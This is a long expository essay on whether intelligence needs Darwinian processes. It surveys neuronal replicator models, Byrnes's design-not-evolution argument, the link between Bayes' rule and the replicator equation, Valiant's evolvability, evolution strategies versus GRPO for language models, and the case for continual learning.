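Supporters of neural copying want to explain where new hypotheses come from. *Cognitive Architecture with Evolutionary Dynamics Solves Insight Problem* points out that Bayesian theories of the brain explain how it chooses among existing hypotheses but not how it generates new ones. Deutsch makes the same complaint about Bayesian updating. Errors in copying could produce new hypotheses as variants of existing ones.

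Calvin called the brain a "Darwin machine" in 1987. He proposed that a pattern of firing can copy itself across the cortex, the brain's outer layer, until it fills an array of hexagons. For this to work, activity would have to spread in a ring around each pyramidal cell, a common type of cortical neuron. Fernando and colleagues say that there is no evidence for the ring and that nobody had produced a working model of his proposal.

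Fernando, Szathmáry and others set out to build working models. Their neuronal replicator hypothesis holds that the brain contains real units of evolution, which pass information to one another. A 2008 model copied wiring using topographic maps, which are bundles of parallel connections that link each cell in one layer to a matching cell in another. When cells in the first layer fire, their partners in the second fire in a similar order. A known learning rule strengthens a synapse when the sending cell fires just before the receiving cell, so the second layer gradually reconstructs the first circuit by growing connections that would produce the same firing. Copying errors arise because different circuits can produce the same firing, and the larger the circuit, the more alternatives there are. With extra cells to correct errors, simulated circuits of 20 to 30 neurons could evolve towards a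 wiring that the modellers had chosen in advance.

A 2010 model copied activity instead. Its neurons were bistable, so each could stay on or off, and a row of them could hold a string such as 0111. Inhibitory cells acted as gates, and a topographic map carried the states of one row to another. This resembles the way DNA is copied, element by element. This kind of copying changes the cells' activity but need not change their synapses, so in principle a network with fixed connections could do it.

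### Evolution among stored memories

Szilágyi and colleagues built their model from attractor networks, which can recall a whole memory from part of it. Each neuron in such a network connects to all the others and is either on or off. The network learns a pattern by adjusting these connections, and if it later receives a damaged version, it usually settles into the original. The networks in this model could also learn new patterns one at a time while gradually forgetting the oldest.

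In each round of the basic search, every network receives a slightly altered copy of the best pattern so far and settles into an output. The program scores the outputs and picks the best. Some networks then learn an altered copy of it, and all of them receive new copies as their next input. A good pattern therefore spreads both as activity and as stored memory. Errors arise when a network recalls a pattern imperfectly, when noise changes a pattern on its way between networks, or when a network settles into a blend of several patterns it has learned, much as sexual reproduction combines genes.

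When the modellers switched learning off, the networks found the best pattern any of them already stored, but they could not improve on it because new variants did not survive. In another test the target alternated between two patterns, and networks that had already learned both could still recall the right one after learning stopped. So in this model, networks with fixed connections can reuse old solutions but cannot accumulate new ones.

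The hardest test had a single best pattern of 100 bits among 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possibilities, with many good but inferior patterns that could mislead the search. A hundred populations of ten networks, with 100,000 neurons in all, found it in about 10,000 steps. The search was easier than the number of possibilities suggests, because the pattern consisted of ten blocks that contributed to the score separately. Someone who knew where the blocks lay could have tried all 1,024 versions of each. The networks were not given the blocks' locations, but in this test the program itself helped by mutating and recombining their outputs.

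Too much noise slowed the search. In a simpler test with 200-bit patterns, the networks were fastest when noise changed about 0.3% to 0.7% of the bits in each input, or roughly one bit per copy. Above this range, the number of generations they needed rose rapidly, because the copies no longer resembled their parents closely enough. Szilágyi and colleagues tried rates of up to 1% and reported no level at which the networks lost what they had gained.

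The model's designers estimate that a brain might manage several dozen generations a minute if its synapses changed within about a second. At 50 a minute, the 10,000 generations needed for the model's most impressive result would take more than three hours, far too long for a flash of insight, though a brain could solve smaller problems faster. The model also connects every neuron in a network to every other, which the designers admit is unrealistic.

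### Networks that train one another

In *Novelty and imitation within the brain* (2021), Czégel, Giaffar and colleagues worked with signals that vary over time. The connections among the 1,000 neurons in each network were fixed, and only those to a single output neuron could change. In every generation, each network compared its signal with those of its neighbours. If a neighbour had a better one, the network adjusted its output connections until it produced roughly the same signal. The copies contained errors because this training was imperfect, and in some experiments the modellers also added random noise to the learned signal.

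Czégel and colleagues used the networks to look for the shortest round trip through ten Hungarian cities. The heights of the signal at ten moments determined the order of the cities. In the run they present, a hundred networks found the shortest route after 11 generations. By then the networks had produced only about 1,200 signals, and there are 181,440 possible round trips, so that many random guesses would have had less than a 1% chance of finding the shortest. The problem is very small and this is a single run, which they offer as an illustration, not as a rival to specialised programs. They also tried strings of 20 bits in which the value of one bit depends on others, and the best solutions improved in occasional jumps.

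Unlike Szilágyi and colleagues, Czégel and colleagues found a level of noise above which populations could no longer keep good signals and build on them over 200 generations. Results dropped sharply above this level, whereas weakening selection made them worse only gradually. Geneticists call the equivalent in organisms the error threshold, the mutation rate beyond which errors destroy good variants faster than selection can preserve them. Czégel and colleagues varied the noise from 0 to 147, measured as the sum of its squared size across the signal. This measure is specific to their artificial signals, so we cannot infer from the threshold how much noise a brain could tolerate.

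In both models, the modellers supply the formula that determines which patterns are good. A brain would have to judge its own patterns. Czégel and colleagues suggest that the striatum, which is involved in reward, might do this, and Szilágyi and colleagues propose a circuit through the basal ganglia, of which the striatum is a part. Naming a region does not explain how it would recognise a promising scientific theory or a bad line in a poem. Hoeppner's objection that competition alone does not produce criticism therefore applies here too.

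### Evidence from real brains

All these demonstrations of evolving patterns are computer simulations. *Coupled Hebbian learning and evolutionary dynamics in a formal model* (2015) acknowledged that nobody had yet verified the neuronal replicator hypothesis by experiment. Csillag, Giaffar and colleagues (2025) still described fast Darwinian dynamics in brains as hypothesised in *From Bayes to Darwin*. They used another computational model to study how the ability could have arisen. They started with pairs of units that pass noisy information to each other, and selected groups of units for how accurately they infer the statistics of their surroundings. Darwinian evolution gradually emerged inside the groups.

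Experiments have found some of what this view requires. Szilágyi and colleagues cite work that used light to control neurons in awake mice and found attractor networks in the visual cortex. Fernando and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which one neuron acquired the response characteristics of another, which they regard as the simplest possible case of copying. They also cite evidence that repeated stimulation can shape the connections in cultured brain tissue, and that cells firing in a rat's hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, can produce lasting changes in synapses. They call this evidence circumstantial. It makes copying more plausible, but it doesn't show a brain copying a whole circuit or making further copies from a copy.

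Fernando and colleagues accept that perhaps nothing larger than a synapse evolves in the brain. In that case, people would be generally intelligent without ideas that copy themselves, and the human mind would not be evidence that a general intelligence needs such ideas. They also warn that neural copying would be easy to miss, so the lack of recordings of it is only weak evidence against it.

To confirm copying with heredity, an experimenter would have to follow a change through at least two rounds of copying. The experimenter could make a small, arbitrary change to a pattern in one region and see whether the same change appears in a second. Without such a change, a match might only mean that both regions were responding to the same input, or that the second had already stored the pattern. With the first region silenced, the second would then have to pass the change on to a third. This would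 establish heredity, but for evolution, patterns that served the animal's task better would also have to spread to more places, over enough generations for improvements to accumulate.

Fernando and colleagues suggest starting with slices and cultures of brain tissue, where researchers could measure how accurately one circuit copies another and how large a circuit can be before the copies fail. Under the standard that Czégel and colleagues propose, this copying would count as "replication" if it were accurate enough for a population to keep its gains under selection.

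## The view that intelligence can be designed without evolution

Even if patterns do evolve in the brain, an engineer might build an intelligence in which nothing evolves. On this view, natural selection is one way of finding a good mechanism, and people have other ways. Byrnes defended the view in 2021 against colleagues who expected artificial general intelligence to arrive much as the human brain had. They forecast that people would run an automated search that produces another algorithm, that the search would do most of the design, and that that algorithm could then think without the search running. Byrnes accepts that any two of these claims might hold but doubts that all three will. He instead compares the genome to code written by programmers, with engineers in the role of evolution.

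### Flight, learning algorithms and slow trials

Byrnes expects engineers to develop intelligence by studying the brain, working out general principles, testing hypotheses and using some trial and error. The Wright brothers approached flight in a similar way, borrowing ideas from soaring birds without building generations of aircraft by selecting and varying the ones that flew best. Robot builders took the same approach to walking.

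Campbell would point to the engineers' trial and error. One commenter on the essay also suggested adding evolution to the comparison, in the form of code libraries competing in an industry over thousands of days. Programmers copy and modify one another's code, and they copy the better code more often, so a whole industry may come close to a Darwinian process. But even if engineers arrive at a design this way, the resulting program need not contain anything that evolves.

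Byrnes also argues that people wrote every well-known learning algorithm, such as temporal-difference learning, which corrects each prediction using the one that follows it. He thinks this is because automated search suits programs that run quickly and are too complicated for people to write. An image classifier, for example, can label thousands of pictures a second and has to account for the shape and colour of every kind of truck. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may run for weeks on a supercomputer and rests on a few general principles, such as that something seen once will probably turn up again.

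The time and computing power needed to run a learner limit how much information a search over learners can gain. Suppose an early artificial mind needs a year to build a picture of the world, and a company runs 30 versions side by side. Picking the best of 30 supplies about five bits of information (log₂ 30), so ten years would supply about 50. Byrnes likewise expects a search over slow learners to gain only dozens of bits. That could tune a few settings in an algorithm people had already designed, but it could not produce one they would never have thought of. By contrast, the training of AlphaStar, a program that plays the computer game StarCraft, drew on many gigabytes of experience. Natural selection had far more time than any company has.

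Byrnes points out that the human genome holds less than a gigabyte, while the neocortex has more than 100 trillion synapses. He acknowledges that estimates of how much information synapses store are very uncertain, but he still concludes that people learn almost all their knowledge during their lives. If so, engineers need to supply only about as much information as a genome holds, and training can supply the rest.

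A commenter objected that an evolutionary search for reinforcement learning algorithms, run by Co-Reyes and colleagues in 2021, had arrived at temporal-difference learning. Byrnes replied that the search chose among fewer than 2¹⁰⁴ formulas, so it contributed at most 104 bits to a program that also contained probably thousands of lines of human code. Co-Reyes and colleagues had also deliberately made their search language broad enough to include existing algorithms. Byrnes's reply is a good answer about that experiment, but it doesn't show that larger searches would find nothing more.

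His argument about efficiency is less secure. Training a neural network to sort a list may produce a method that multiplies matrices, which is much slower than an ordinary sorting program. Byrnes expects a learning algorithm found this way to run orders of magnitude slower than a human design. A commenter expected a slowdown of well under ten times for almost any useful algorithm, provided that the network suited its hardware, but neither of them had measured it.

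### What large language models have shown since

Language models since 2021 support Byrnes in part. He expected progress to come from better human-written learning algorithms, and people wrote the algorithms that train these models. People also designed the transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3 and its successors, and devised Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which trains a model on its own attempts at a problem. GRPO became a standard method after its use in the model DeepSeek-R1, according to *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026). Byrnes also took GPT-3 as strong evidence that a simple learning algorithm with a very simple objective could learn a common-sense model of the world.

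But nobody designed the finished models the way the Wright brothers designed a wing. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, complains that engineers cannot take a trained network apart and modify its components, as they can with nearly everything else they build. Byrnes himself says that if a programmer can look at a system and have no idea why it works, that is a sign that a search has done most of the design work, and language models largely fit that description. A commenter made the related point that machine learning, unlike aeronautics, already depended on massive automated search, which weakens flight as a precedent. Byrnes accepted that "outside views only go so far".

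GPT-3 also led Byrnes to concede, in an update to the essay, that the trained model is in a sense a learning algorithm itself, and that an automated search had developed it. He did not count it as an exception because he doubted that this kind of learning could be enough for general intelligence. One commenter replied that GPT-3 could read a 1,000-word article and then answer questions about it, which seemed to meet Byrnes's description of a learning algorithm as something that understands a subject better after reading a book. The commenter expected models to handle longer and longer texts, and context windows have since grown to the length of many novels.

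The argument about slow trials did not rule this out, because it depended on the assumption that every trial would last long enough for a mind to form from nothing. A network that predicts text gets a training signal at every word, and it often predicts better if it uses earlier text from the same document. So gradient descent could shape a modest learner through a vast number of very short trials.

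The dispute over whether GPT-3 and its successors really learn from their context is partly about words. Erden calls the "learning" in "in-context learning" a misnomer because nothing in the model changes permanently. Byrnes raises a more substantial doubt. He thinks a model cannot keep building new ideas on recently learned ones unless its weights change. If he is wrong, an automated search will have designed the crucial part of an intelligence, and his forecast will have failed. But that search would be gradient descent, which Byrnes groups with evolution for his argument. Someone who thinks intelligence requires a Darwinian process could count this result as support only if gradient descent is a Darwinian process.

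### The match between selection and Bayes' rule

In one respect learning and selection match exactly. Suppose a householder finds a damp patch on the ceiling. She thinks the cause is a leaking pipe with probability 0.5, condensation with probability 0.3 or a leaking roof with probability 0.2. That night it rains and the patch spreads, which she would have expected with probability 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, depending on the cause. Bayes' rule tells her to multiply each initial probability by the probability of what she saw, and then to divide by the total so that the results add up to 1:

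| Cause | Before | Chance of spreading | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Condensation | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Roof | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.41 | 1.00 |

A population of 1,000 insects might contain three types in the proportions 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with each insect leaving an average of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 surviving offspring, depending on its type. The next generation then has 100, 150 and 160 insects of the three types, or 410 in all, and the new proportions are again 0.24, 0.37 and 0.39. This is the standard calculation for natural selection, and biologists call it the replicator equation. In the householder's case, the probability of the evidence corresponds to fitness, and the total of 0.41 corresponds to average fitness.

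Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, set out term by term how Bayes' rule corresponds to the replicator equation. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, found the correspondence independently. Both note that Bayes' rule is the simpler of the two. In biology, a type's fitness can depend on how common the other types are. For example, a harmless butterfly that looks like a poisonous one does well only while most butterflies of that appearance are poisonous. In Bayes' rule, how well a hypothesis predicts the evidence does not depend on how widely it is believed, so a leaking roof is equally likely to cause a damp patch however many people think the roof is leaking.

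From this match, somebody who believes that thinking is Darwinian can conclude that all Bayesian learning is Darwinian too, including a spam filter's. A sceptic can answer that if even a spam filter is Darwinian, we learn very little about minds by calling them Darwinian. Harper partly supports the sceptic by pointing out that the replicator equation needs no biological assumptions, which is also true of the Price equation. On the strict definition the sceptic is right. The householder's reasoning is selectionist but not Darwinian, because she adjusts three numbers and copies nothing.

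The equation also does not explain where new hypotheses come from. Shalizi describes Bayesian updating as natural selection "without variation", which favours the hypotheses that predict best and makes the population less diverse. If the patch spreads the same way on a second rainy night, the probabilities become 0.09, 0.34 and 0.57. However many nights the householder watches, she will never conclude that the bath upstairs is overflowing, because she gave that idea zero probability at the start and zero times anything is zero. Deutsch's complaint that Bayesian updating cannot produce a new guess therefore also applies to the replicator equation.

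Adding mutation does not solve the problem. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) shows that selection with mutation matches Bayesian filtering, a method for tracking something that changes between observations. For the householder, mutation would mean allowing for a small chance that the roof had started to leak since yesterday. That moves some probability from one listed cause to another, but it doesn't add the overflowing bath to the list.

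### Evolution as a restricted kind of learning

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked what evolution can learn. In 1984 he had founded the theory of "probably approximately correct" learning, which studies the rules that a learner can pick up from examples in a feasible amount of time. Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, treats natural selection as a severely restricted learner of this kind. An ordinary learner can examine each example and work out what went wrong, but in Valiant's model of evolution, only the total performance of each variant over many experiences affects what happens next.

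He supposes that an organism faces conditions *x*, each a combination of *n* yes-or-no facts, and that there is an ideal response *f*(*x*) of +1 or −1 to each. The organism's actual response is *r*(*x*), and *D*(*x*) is how often the conditions occur. Its performance is

Perf(*r*) = Σ *f*(*x*) · *r*(*x*) · *D*(*x*),

which is 1 if the organism always responds ideally, −1 if it never does and 0 if it is right half the time.

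Suppose a cell should make a certain protein exactly when proteins 1 and 4 are both present, and every protein is present half the time, independently of the others. A cell that responds to protein 2 alone scores 0. If a mutation makes it respond to protein 1 instead, it is right three quarters of the time and scores 0.5. If another mutation then adds protein 4 to the condition, it scores 1. Selection can follow this path because every step raises the score. With *n* proteins, mutations that add, remove or swap one protein give only about *n*² variants (about 10,000 for 100 proteins), so a moderate population can try them all. Valiant proved that rules of this type can evolve from any starting point within feasible limits.

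He also showed that parity rules cannot evolve in this model. Under a parity rule, a cell should respond when an odd number of proteins from a particular set are present. A cell that applies the rule to the wrong set scores exactly 0, even if the set is wrong by only one protein. The score therefore doesn't show which sets are nearly right, and with 50 proteins there are about 10¹⁵ sets to try. A learner that can look at individual cases can treat them as simultaneous equations and solve for the set, so evolution in this model is strictly weaker than learning in general.

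Vitaly Feldman identified the restriction exactly in 2008. His theorem, as stated in *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020), is that a class of rules can evolve if and only if a learner could acquire it through "correlational" queries, which measure roughly how well a proposed rule agrees with the right answers on average. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) extended the equivalence to cases in which the ideal rule changes over time. In *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (2010), Feldman found a large new class of evolution algorithms and concluded that evolvability was more versatile than people had reason to suspect.

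These results support the view that evolution is one kind of learning among several, but they prove little about minds. *Review of Probably Approximate Correct, by Leslie Valiant* says that Valiant identifies Darwinian evolution with "a narrow class of algorithms". If ideas copied themselves in someone's head and she used particular failures to decide how to vary them, the process could be Darwinian without being subject to his limits. The theorems also don't limit what the products of evolution can learn, since natural selection produced people, who can solve parity puzzles.

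### Three ways to train a language model

Developers can now improve the same model by methods that differ greatly in how closely they resemble natural selection. Gradient descent works backwards through a single network to calculate how each weight contributed to the error, then adjusts the weights, and each new version replaces the last.

In reinforcement learning on sampled attempts, the model writes several answers to the same question and a program marks them. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each mark and divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer counts for +1.73 and each wrong one for −0.58. The answers vary and compete, but they do not produce further answers. Instead, gradient descent adjusts the model's weights to make the better answers more likely.

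Evolution strategies vary the weights instead. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) made 30 copies of a model in each round, added a little random noise to every weight of each copy, and scored the copies on a task. They then changed the original by an average of the 30 random changes, weighted by score, so that it moved towards the changes in copies that scored above average and away from the changes in copies that scored below average.

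| Method | Multiplication | Heredity | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | No, one network changes | No copies to inherit anything, though each version keeps most of the last | No, the program calculates a single change |
| Reinforcement learning on sampled attempts | No, answers do not write answers | Only indirectly, as the model becomes likelier to write similar answers | Yes, among answers |
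| Evolution strategies | Partly, the model has 30 offspring but they have none | Yes, offspring keep the parent's weights with small changes | Yes, at random among weights |

The earliest evolution strategy, from 1965, came close to natural selection because it compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better one. In the modern version, no offspring survives, and the next parent combines the changes from all of them, reversing those that did badly. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes the method as a way to approximate a gradient with random changes to the weights. On this description, the method is related to gradient descent but uses only scores.

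Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* how far evolution strategies have moved from natural selection. They trained a model with seven billion weights on small Sudoku puzzles. Partway through the run, almost none of the model's offspring did better than their parent, but the parent kept improving. A breeder who kept only offspring that beat their parent would have made no progress.

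The explanation is that bad offspring still carry information. Suppose a parent scores 80 and its four offspring score 70, 72, 74 and 76. All four are worse because a large random change to every weight does damage, but the two that scored 74 and 76 probably moved in slightly better directions. The method adds the changes from these two, which scored above the average of 73, and subtracts the changes from the others. Dailey and colleagues also tried taking a small step towards the best of 30 offspring in each round. The model improved, but less than with the weighted average. With smaller random changes, some offspring did beat their parent, but training was slower.

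Dailey and colleagues calculated how much of each step is useful in a simplified case where the score changes at a constant rate in every direction. If the useful part has length *α*, the random part has a typical length of *α*√((*d* − 1)/*N*), where *d* is the number of weights and *N* the number of offspring. With seven billion weights and 30 offspring, the random part is about 15,000 times as long as the useful part. *Hyper-ES* (2026) argues from similar geometry that the ordinary method is "ineffective and unstable" for large language models, because irrelevant changes accumulate.

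Experiments contradict the claim that evolution strategies are "ineffective", though they leave some doubt about "unstable". Qiu and colleagues tested models on Countdown, which asks for a calculation that reaches a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. The score of a model with seven billion weights rose from 31.2% to 66.8% with evolution strategies, and to at most 55.1% with reinforcement learning. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) disputes this lead, reporting results within three or four percentage points of GRPO's and a loss of earlier abilities in the models. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, found that models largely kept their other abilities under suitable settings, and they blame the losses in the other study on overfitting to small training sets.

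*Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) introduced EGGROLL, a version of the method that saves memory and computation by using much simpler random changes. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) proved that its average step exactly recovers the gradient when the objective is quadratic, and they tested a refinement on models with up to 14 billion weights.

So methods that meet different numbers of the Darwinian conditions can produce similar skills, as the design view predicts. But the language models in these comparisons were already pretrained, so evolution strategies only had to adjust them. The Sudoku run used 500 rounds of 30 offspring, or 15,000 scores. If a score records only how many of the 800 practice problems an offspring solved, it carries less than ten bits of information, and the whole run supplied under 20 kilobytes. The model's weights take up about 14 gigabytes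 at the usual precision. This fits Byrnes's claim that a search with little information can tune a system but cannot design it from scratch.

A population may still be better at keeping a wider range of solutions available. Ba and colleagues trained models on school mathematics problems and measured how often at least one of several answers was correct. GRPO models did worse than the original models, which had not been trained on the task, with both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons. Models trained by evolution strategies improved on average with one, 16 and 32 attempts, although GRPO models gained more with one attempt. GRPO tends to concentrate a model's answers on fewer approaches, much as Bayesian updating concentrates belief on fewer hypotheses.

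This may be partly because different models make different mistakes. If two models solve a problem with probabilities 0.2 and 0.6, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.68. For two attempts by a single model with the average probability of 0.4, the chance is 0.64. Ba and colleagues prove that the final model can retain such an advantage under certain conditions. This is not automatic, because the method ends with one set of weights and discards the population.

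## The view that a general mind must keep learning

Developers normally stop training a language model before they release it, whichever training method they use. Some researchers think a general intelligence could not work that way, because it must keep learning for as long as it is in use. One can hold this view without believing that ideas copy themselves or that thinking is a kind of evolution. A system that is no longer being trained can still change its working state and its notes, so it matters whether each argument for the view requires more than those changes.

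### Learning halfway through a problem

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes argues that an artificial general intelligence would need to keep learning even while answering a single hard question. Suppose it works on the question from time 0 to time 10 and then answers. Byrnes expects what it learns between times 0 and 5 to be essential to its work between times 5 and 10. If he is right, a system that could not learn during use would get stuck partway through. He also accepts a simpler argument, which he calls the boring version, that a system's owners might as well let it keep learning because it will keep getting better.

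He gives an example from economics. A student believes that demand curves usually slope down, which suggests that employers hire fewer people when labour costs more. She then reads that many studies find no unemployment caused by minimum wages. She works out a subtler view that accounts for both, and builds on it from then on. Her brain does this the same way whether she is studying or solving a new problem at work. GPT-3's weights could change only during training, which corresponds to her studying. In use, it had to reconcile the claims in its activations, the temporary values that a network computes as it reads and writes.

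The argument about timing shows only that something must change by time 5 and last until time 10. A model that writes out its reasoning and reads it back meets that requirement with fixed weights. Byrnes gave a further reason to doubt that such a model is enough, in reply to a commenter who suggested that a system could learn linear algebra by editing an external memory. He described someone who takes a job repairing bicycles. She gradually learns thousands of connected things, such as how a loose chain looks and how it feels to the rider, and each comes to mind when she needs it. Byrnes thinks that notes and temporary state lack this structure, so a system that puts more and more into them gets bogged down and misses things. This claim is about how well particular kinds of memory work, and it could be false even if he is right about the timing.

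### Two doubts about a model that learns by itself

Byrnes thinks the alternative to learning during use is a trained model that starts with broad knowledge and can extend it without limit while the training algorithm is off. He knows of no precedent for this in nature. He thinks animals are born with instincts and abilities but no web of connected concepts about the world. He also has two reasons to doubt that training would produce such a model.

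Training tends to reward knowing things over learning them. Suppose developers give a model a biology textbook and then a quiz. The model can pass either by learning from the book or by already knowing the biology. The more it knows beforehand, the less it gains from learning. Developers can reward knowledge alone by hiding the book, but Byrnes could not see how to reward learning in a model that must also start with terabytes of knowledge. Evolution avoided this problem because a genome is too small to hold an adult's knowledge, so a brain could understand the world only by learning about it.

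Developers can partly avoid the difficulty by using material that no model could know in advance, such as the rules of an invented game. Predicting ordinary text also rewards some learning from earlier pages. But this mostly rewards picking up a few new facts over a short stretch, and gives much less practice at the learning Byrnes has in mind, where a learner spends weeks building one new idea on another.

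Byrnes's second doubt is that developers would have to solve the same problem twice. Gradient descent would have to build an understanding of the world in the weights, and the trained model would have to build one in its activations by some other method that nobody understood. He expects developers to succeed at the first, struggle with the second, and then keep running gradient descent while people use the system. But the second might take developers little work if gradient descent found the method for them, as it found GPT-3's limited ability to learn from its context.

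Byrnes thinks neither doubt is conclusive, and he offers a proof that such a system is possible. Someone could take a snapshot of an adult brain and run it forward on a computer. The simulated brain would begin with an adult's knowledge and keep learning, with no evolution or outside training.

The snapshot's simulated synapses would change as it learned, so it does not show that a mind can keep learning with fixed connections. If we count the synapses as weights, the system is not frozen. We could instead count the simulator as the program and the synapses as its data. Then the code stays fixed and only the working state changes. So a large enough state, organised like a brain's connections, could do everything that changing weights do, but a language model's context is organised very differently.

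### Skills and the ability to acquire them

Chollet's definition of intelligence gives another reason to doubt that a frozen system could be intelligent. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) quotes it as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. The measure accounts for the system's prior knowledge, the amount of experience it had, and how hard it was to generalise from that experience. Suppose two people now play a card game equally well, but one had never seen playing cards and has played 20 hands, while the other grew up with a similar game and has played 2,000. By this measure, the first has shown more intelligence. A chess program that never learns would score zero, however well it played.

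Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the computer scientist Yann LeCun, also prefer definitions based on learning. Researchers can time how quickly a system picks up a new task, whereas a test of everything it can do would never end. But they reject the word "general", even for people. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, yet programs that play much better are not hard to write. They conclude that people adapt well only to the kinds of tasks that evolution prepared them for. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that a brain could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have little time, memory or data.

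Neither Chollet's definition nor this dispute specifies where a system must store what it learns. A tester would compare the system's performance before and after some experience, so a frozen model that improved because of notes could score well. Goldfeder and colleagues also recommend world models, which predict how things behave, partly because a system could use one to plan how to do a new task without practice. Planning this way need not change the system's weights.

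The blog post *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, first published in November 2025 as "Frozen skills aren't general intelligence", argues more directly against frozen systems. Its main example is AlphaStar, which learned StarCraft II by imitating human games and then playing against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. The post generously assumes that a human professional has played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, or about 23 years in total. AlphaStar still needed more than 2,500 times as much practice. Some of that gap may reflect what people inherit, which Chollet's definition would take into account.

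AlphaStar's performance after training matters more here. It reached the game's top league, but its win rate there stopped rising. Some leading players guessed that the league's members, only about 200 per region, had met AlphaStar repeatedly and learned how to beat it. The post predicts that a machine like this would have the advantage over a human in a match of five games, but that the human would have the advantage in a hundred games over a month. The evidence is anecdotal, but the point about skill is good. When we say that someone can play StarCraft, we assume that she can also adjust when her opponents try something new. Training AlphaStar in more games would not have given it that ability.

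The post treats frozen weights and frozen skills as the same thing, but they need not be. AlphaStar's problem was that it did not learn from its defeats. A player with fixed weights could keep notes on its last ten defeats and use them to change its opening. The strength of the objection would then depend on how much the notes helped.

*Continual Learning*, another blog post, argues that keeping notes is not enough. It discusses a definition of artificial general intelligence by Hendrycks and colleagues, who assessed AI models on the abilities that psychologists measure in people and scored them at effectively zero for storing long-term memories. The post says that even a model with a good memory would still have to learn from its experiences, by generalising and by refining its internal representations. For example, a household robot might record which plants it watered last week without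 working out that the ones by the window dry out faster. This distinction is useful, but a robot with frozen weights could work out the rule from its records and write that down too. It needs the ability to draw good general conclusions, which it could keep in either its notes or its weights.

### Problems whose best agents never stop learning

The case for continual learning has a formal version in reinforcement learning, where a system, called an agent, learns from rewards for its actions. Most researchers in this field have looked for methods that find a good way of choosing actions, called a policy, and then stop. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) instead defines a kind of problem in which the best agents never stop learning.

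Some problems do not require continued learning. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a checkers program that has provably solved the game, so further learning could not raise its win rate.

To make "never stop learning" precise, Abel and colleagues use four terms:

- A history is everything the agent has done and observed so far.
- An agent is a function that takes a history and gives the probability of each possible next action.
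- A basis is a set of agents that the designer chooses as building blocks, such as all the possible settings of a network's weights.
- A learning rule picks one member of the basis after each history.

An agent stops learning if, from some moment on, it always acts exactly like one particular member of the basis. An agent that never stops learning is a continual learner. A problem is continual if all the best available agents are continual learners.

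Abel and colleagues illustrated this with ten small worlds that shared the same states and actions but differed in their rewards and in what the actions did. At every step, the current world had a one in a thousand chance of changing without warning. They compared two versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action. One version always moved its estimates a tenth of the way towards the latest evidence. The other took smaller and smaller steps until it stopped learning. Over 250 runs, the version that kept learning earned more reward on average. They call this unsurprising, since no fixed policy suits all ten worlds.

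Abel and colleagues prove that, except in a special case, a continual problem stops being continual if the designer chooses a different basis. A frozen language model can work out from its context which of the ten worlds it is in, and whether it counts as a continual learner depends on the basis, even though its behaviour is the same either way. If the basis contains only policies that ignore the past, the model keeps switching between them, so it is a continual learner. If the basis contains every setting of the model's weights, with the context as input, the model has settled on one member from the start and never learns. Abel and colleagues reply that in practice the available hardware and the system's design usually suggest a basis, so the choice is not arbitrary. But they define an agent only in terms of histories and actions, so their definition cannot distinguish a system that changes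 its weights from one that changes its context and acts the same way.

### A world bigger than the learner

The world kept changing in that experiment, but Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, offer a reason to keep learning even if the world stays the same. They call it the big world hypothesis. Amii (2023), a research institute in Alberta, summarised it when Javed gave a talk: for many problems, the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best policy. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, say that such an agent must take in, keep and discard the right information. It may do better by adjusting to the part of the world it is in now, which researchers call tracking, than by settling on a compromise for the whole.

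Suppose a courier's program predicts how long each delivery will take. The route never changes. It has 20 houses that take 2 minutes each, then 20 flats that take 10 minutes each, then 20 more houses, and so on. The program can store only one number, its prediction *m*, and cannot see what kind of building comes next. If it always predicts 6 minutes, it is wrong by 4 minutes every time, and no other fixed prediction has a smaller average error. But it could instead adjust *m* after each delivery, using the actual time *x*:

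*m* ← *m* + 0.5 · (*x* − *m*)

When the houses end and the flats begin, *m* is about 2. The errors are then 8, 4, 2, 1 and so on, which add up to about 16 minutes. The average error over 20 deliveries is therefore 0.8 minutes, a fifth of the fixed prediction's average error.

If houses and flats alternated one by one, the fixed prediction would be better, because the adjusting program would soon be wrong by about 5.3 minutes every time. A program with enough memory to store the whole route could make perfect predictions and stop learning. So the advantage of tracking depends on the learner being small and on its surroundings staying similar for a while. Behdin and colleagues cite a similar 2007 result by Sutton and others, in which tracking beat settling on one answer in an unchanging environment because the learner could not observe everything it needed to know.

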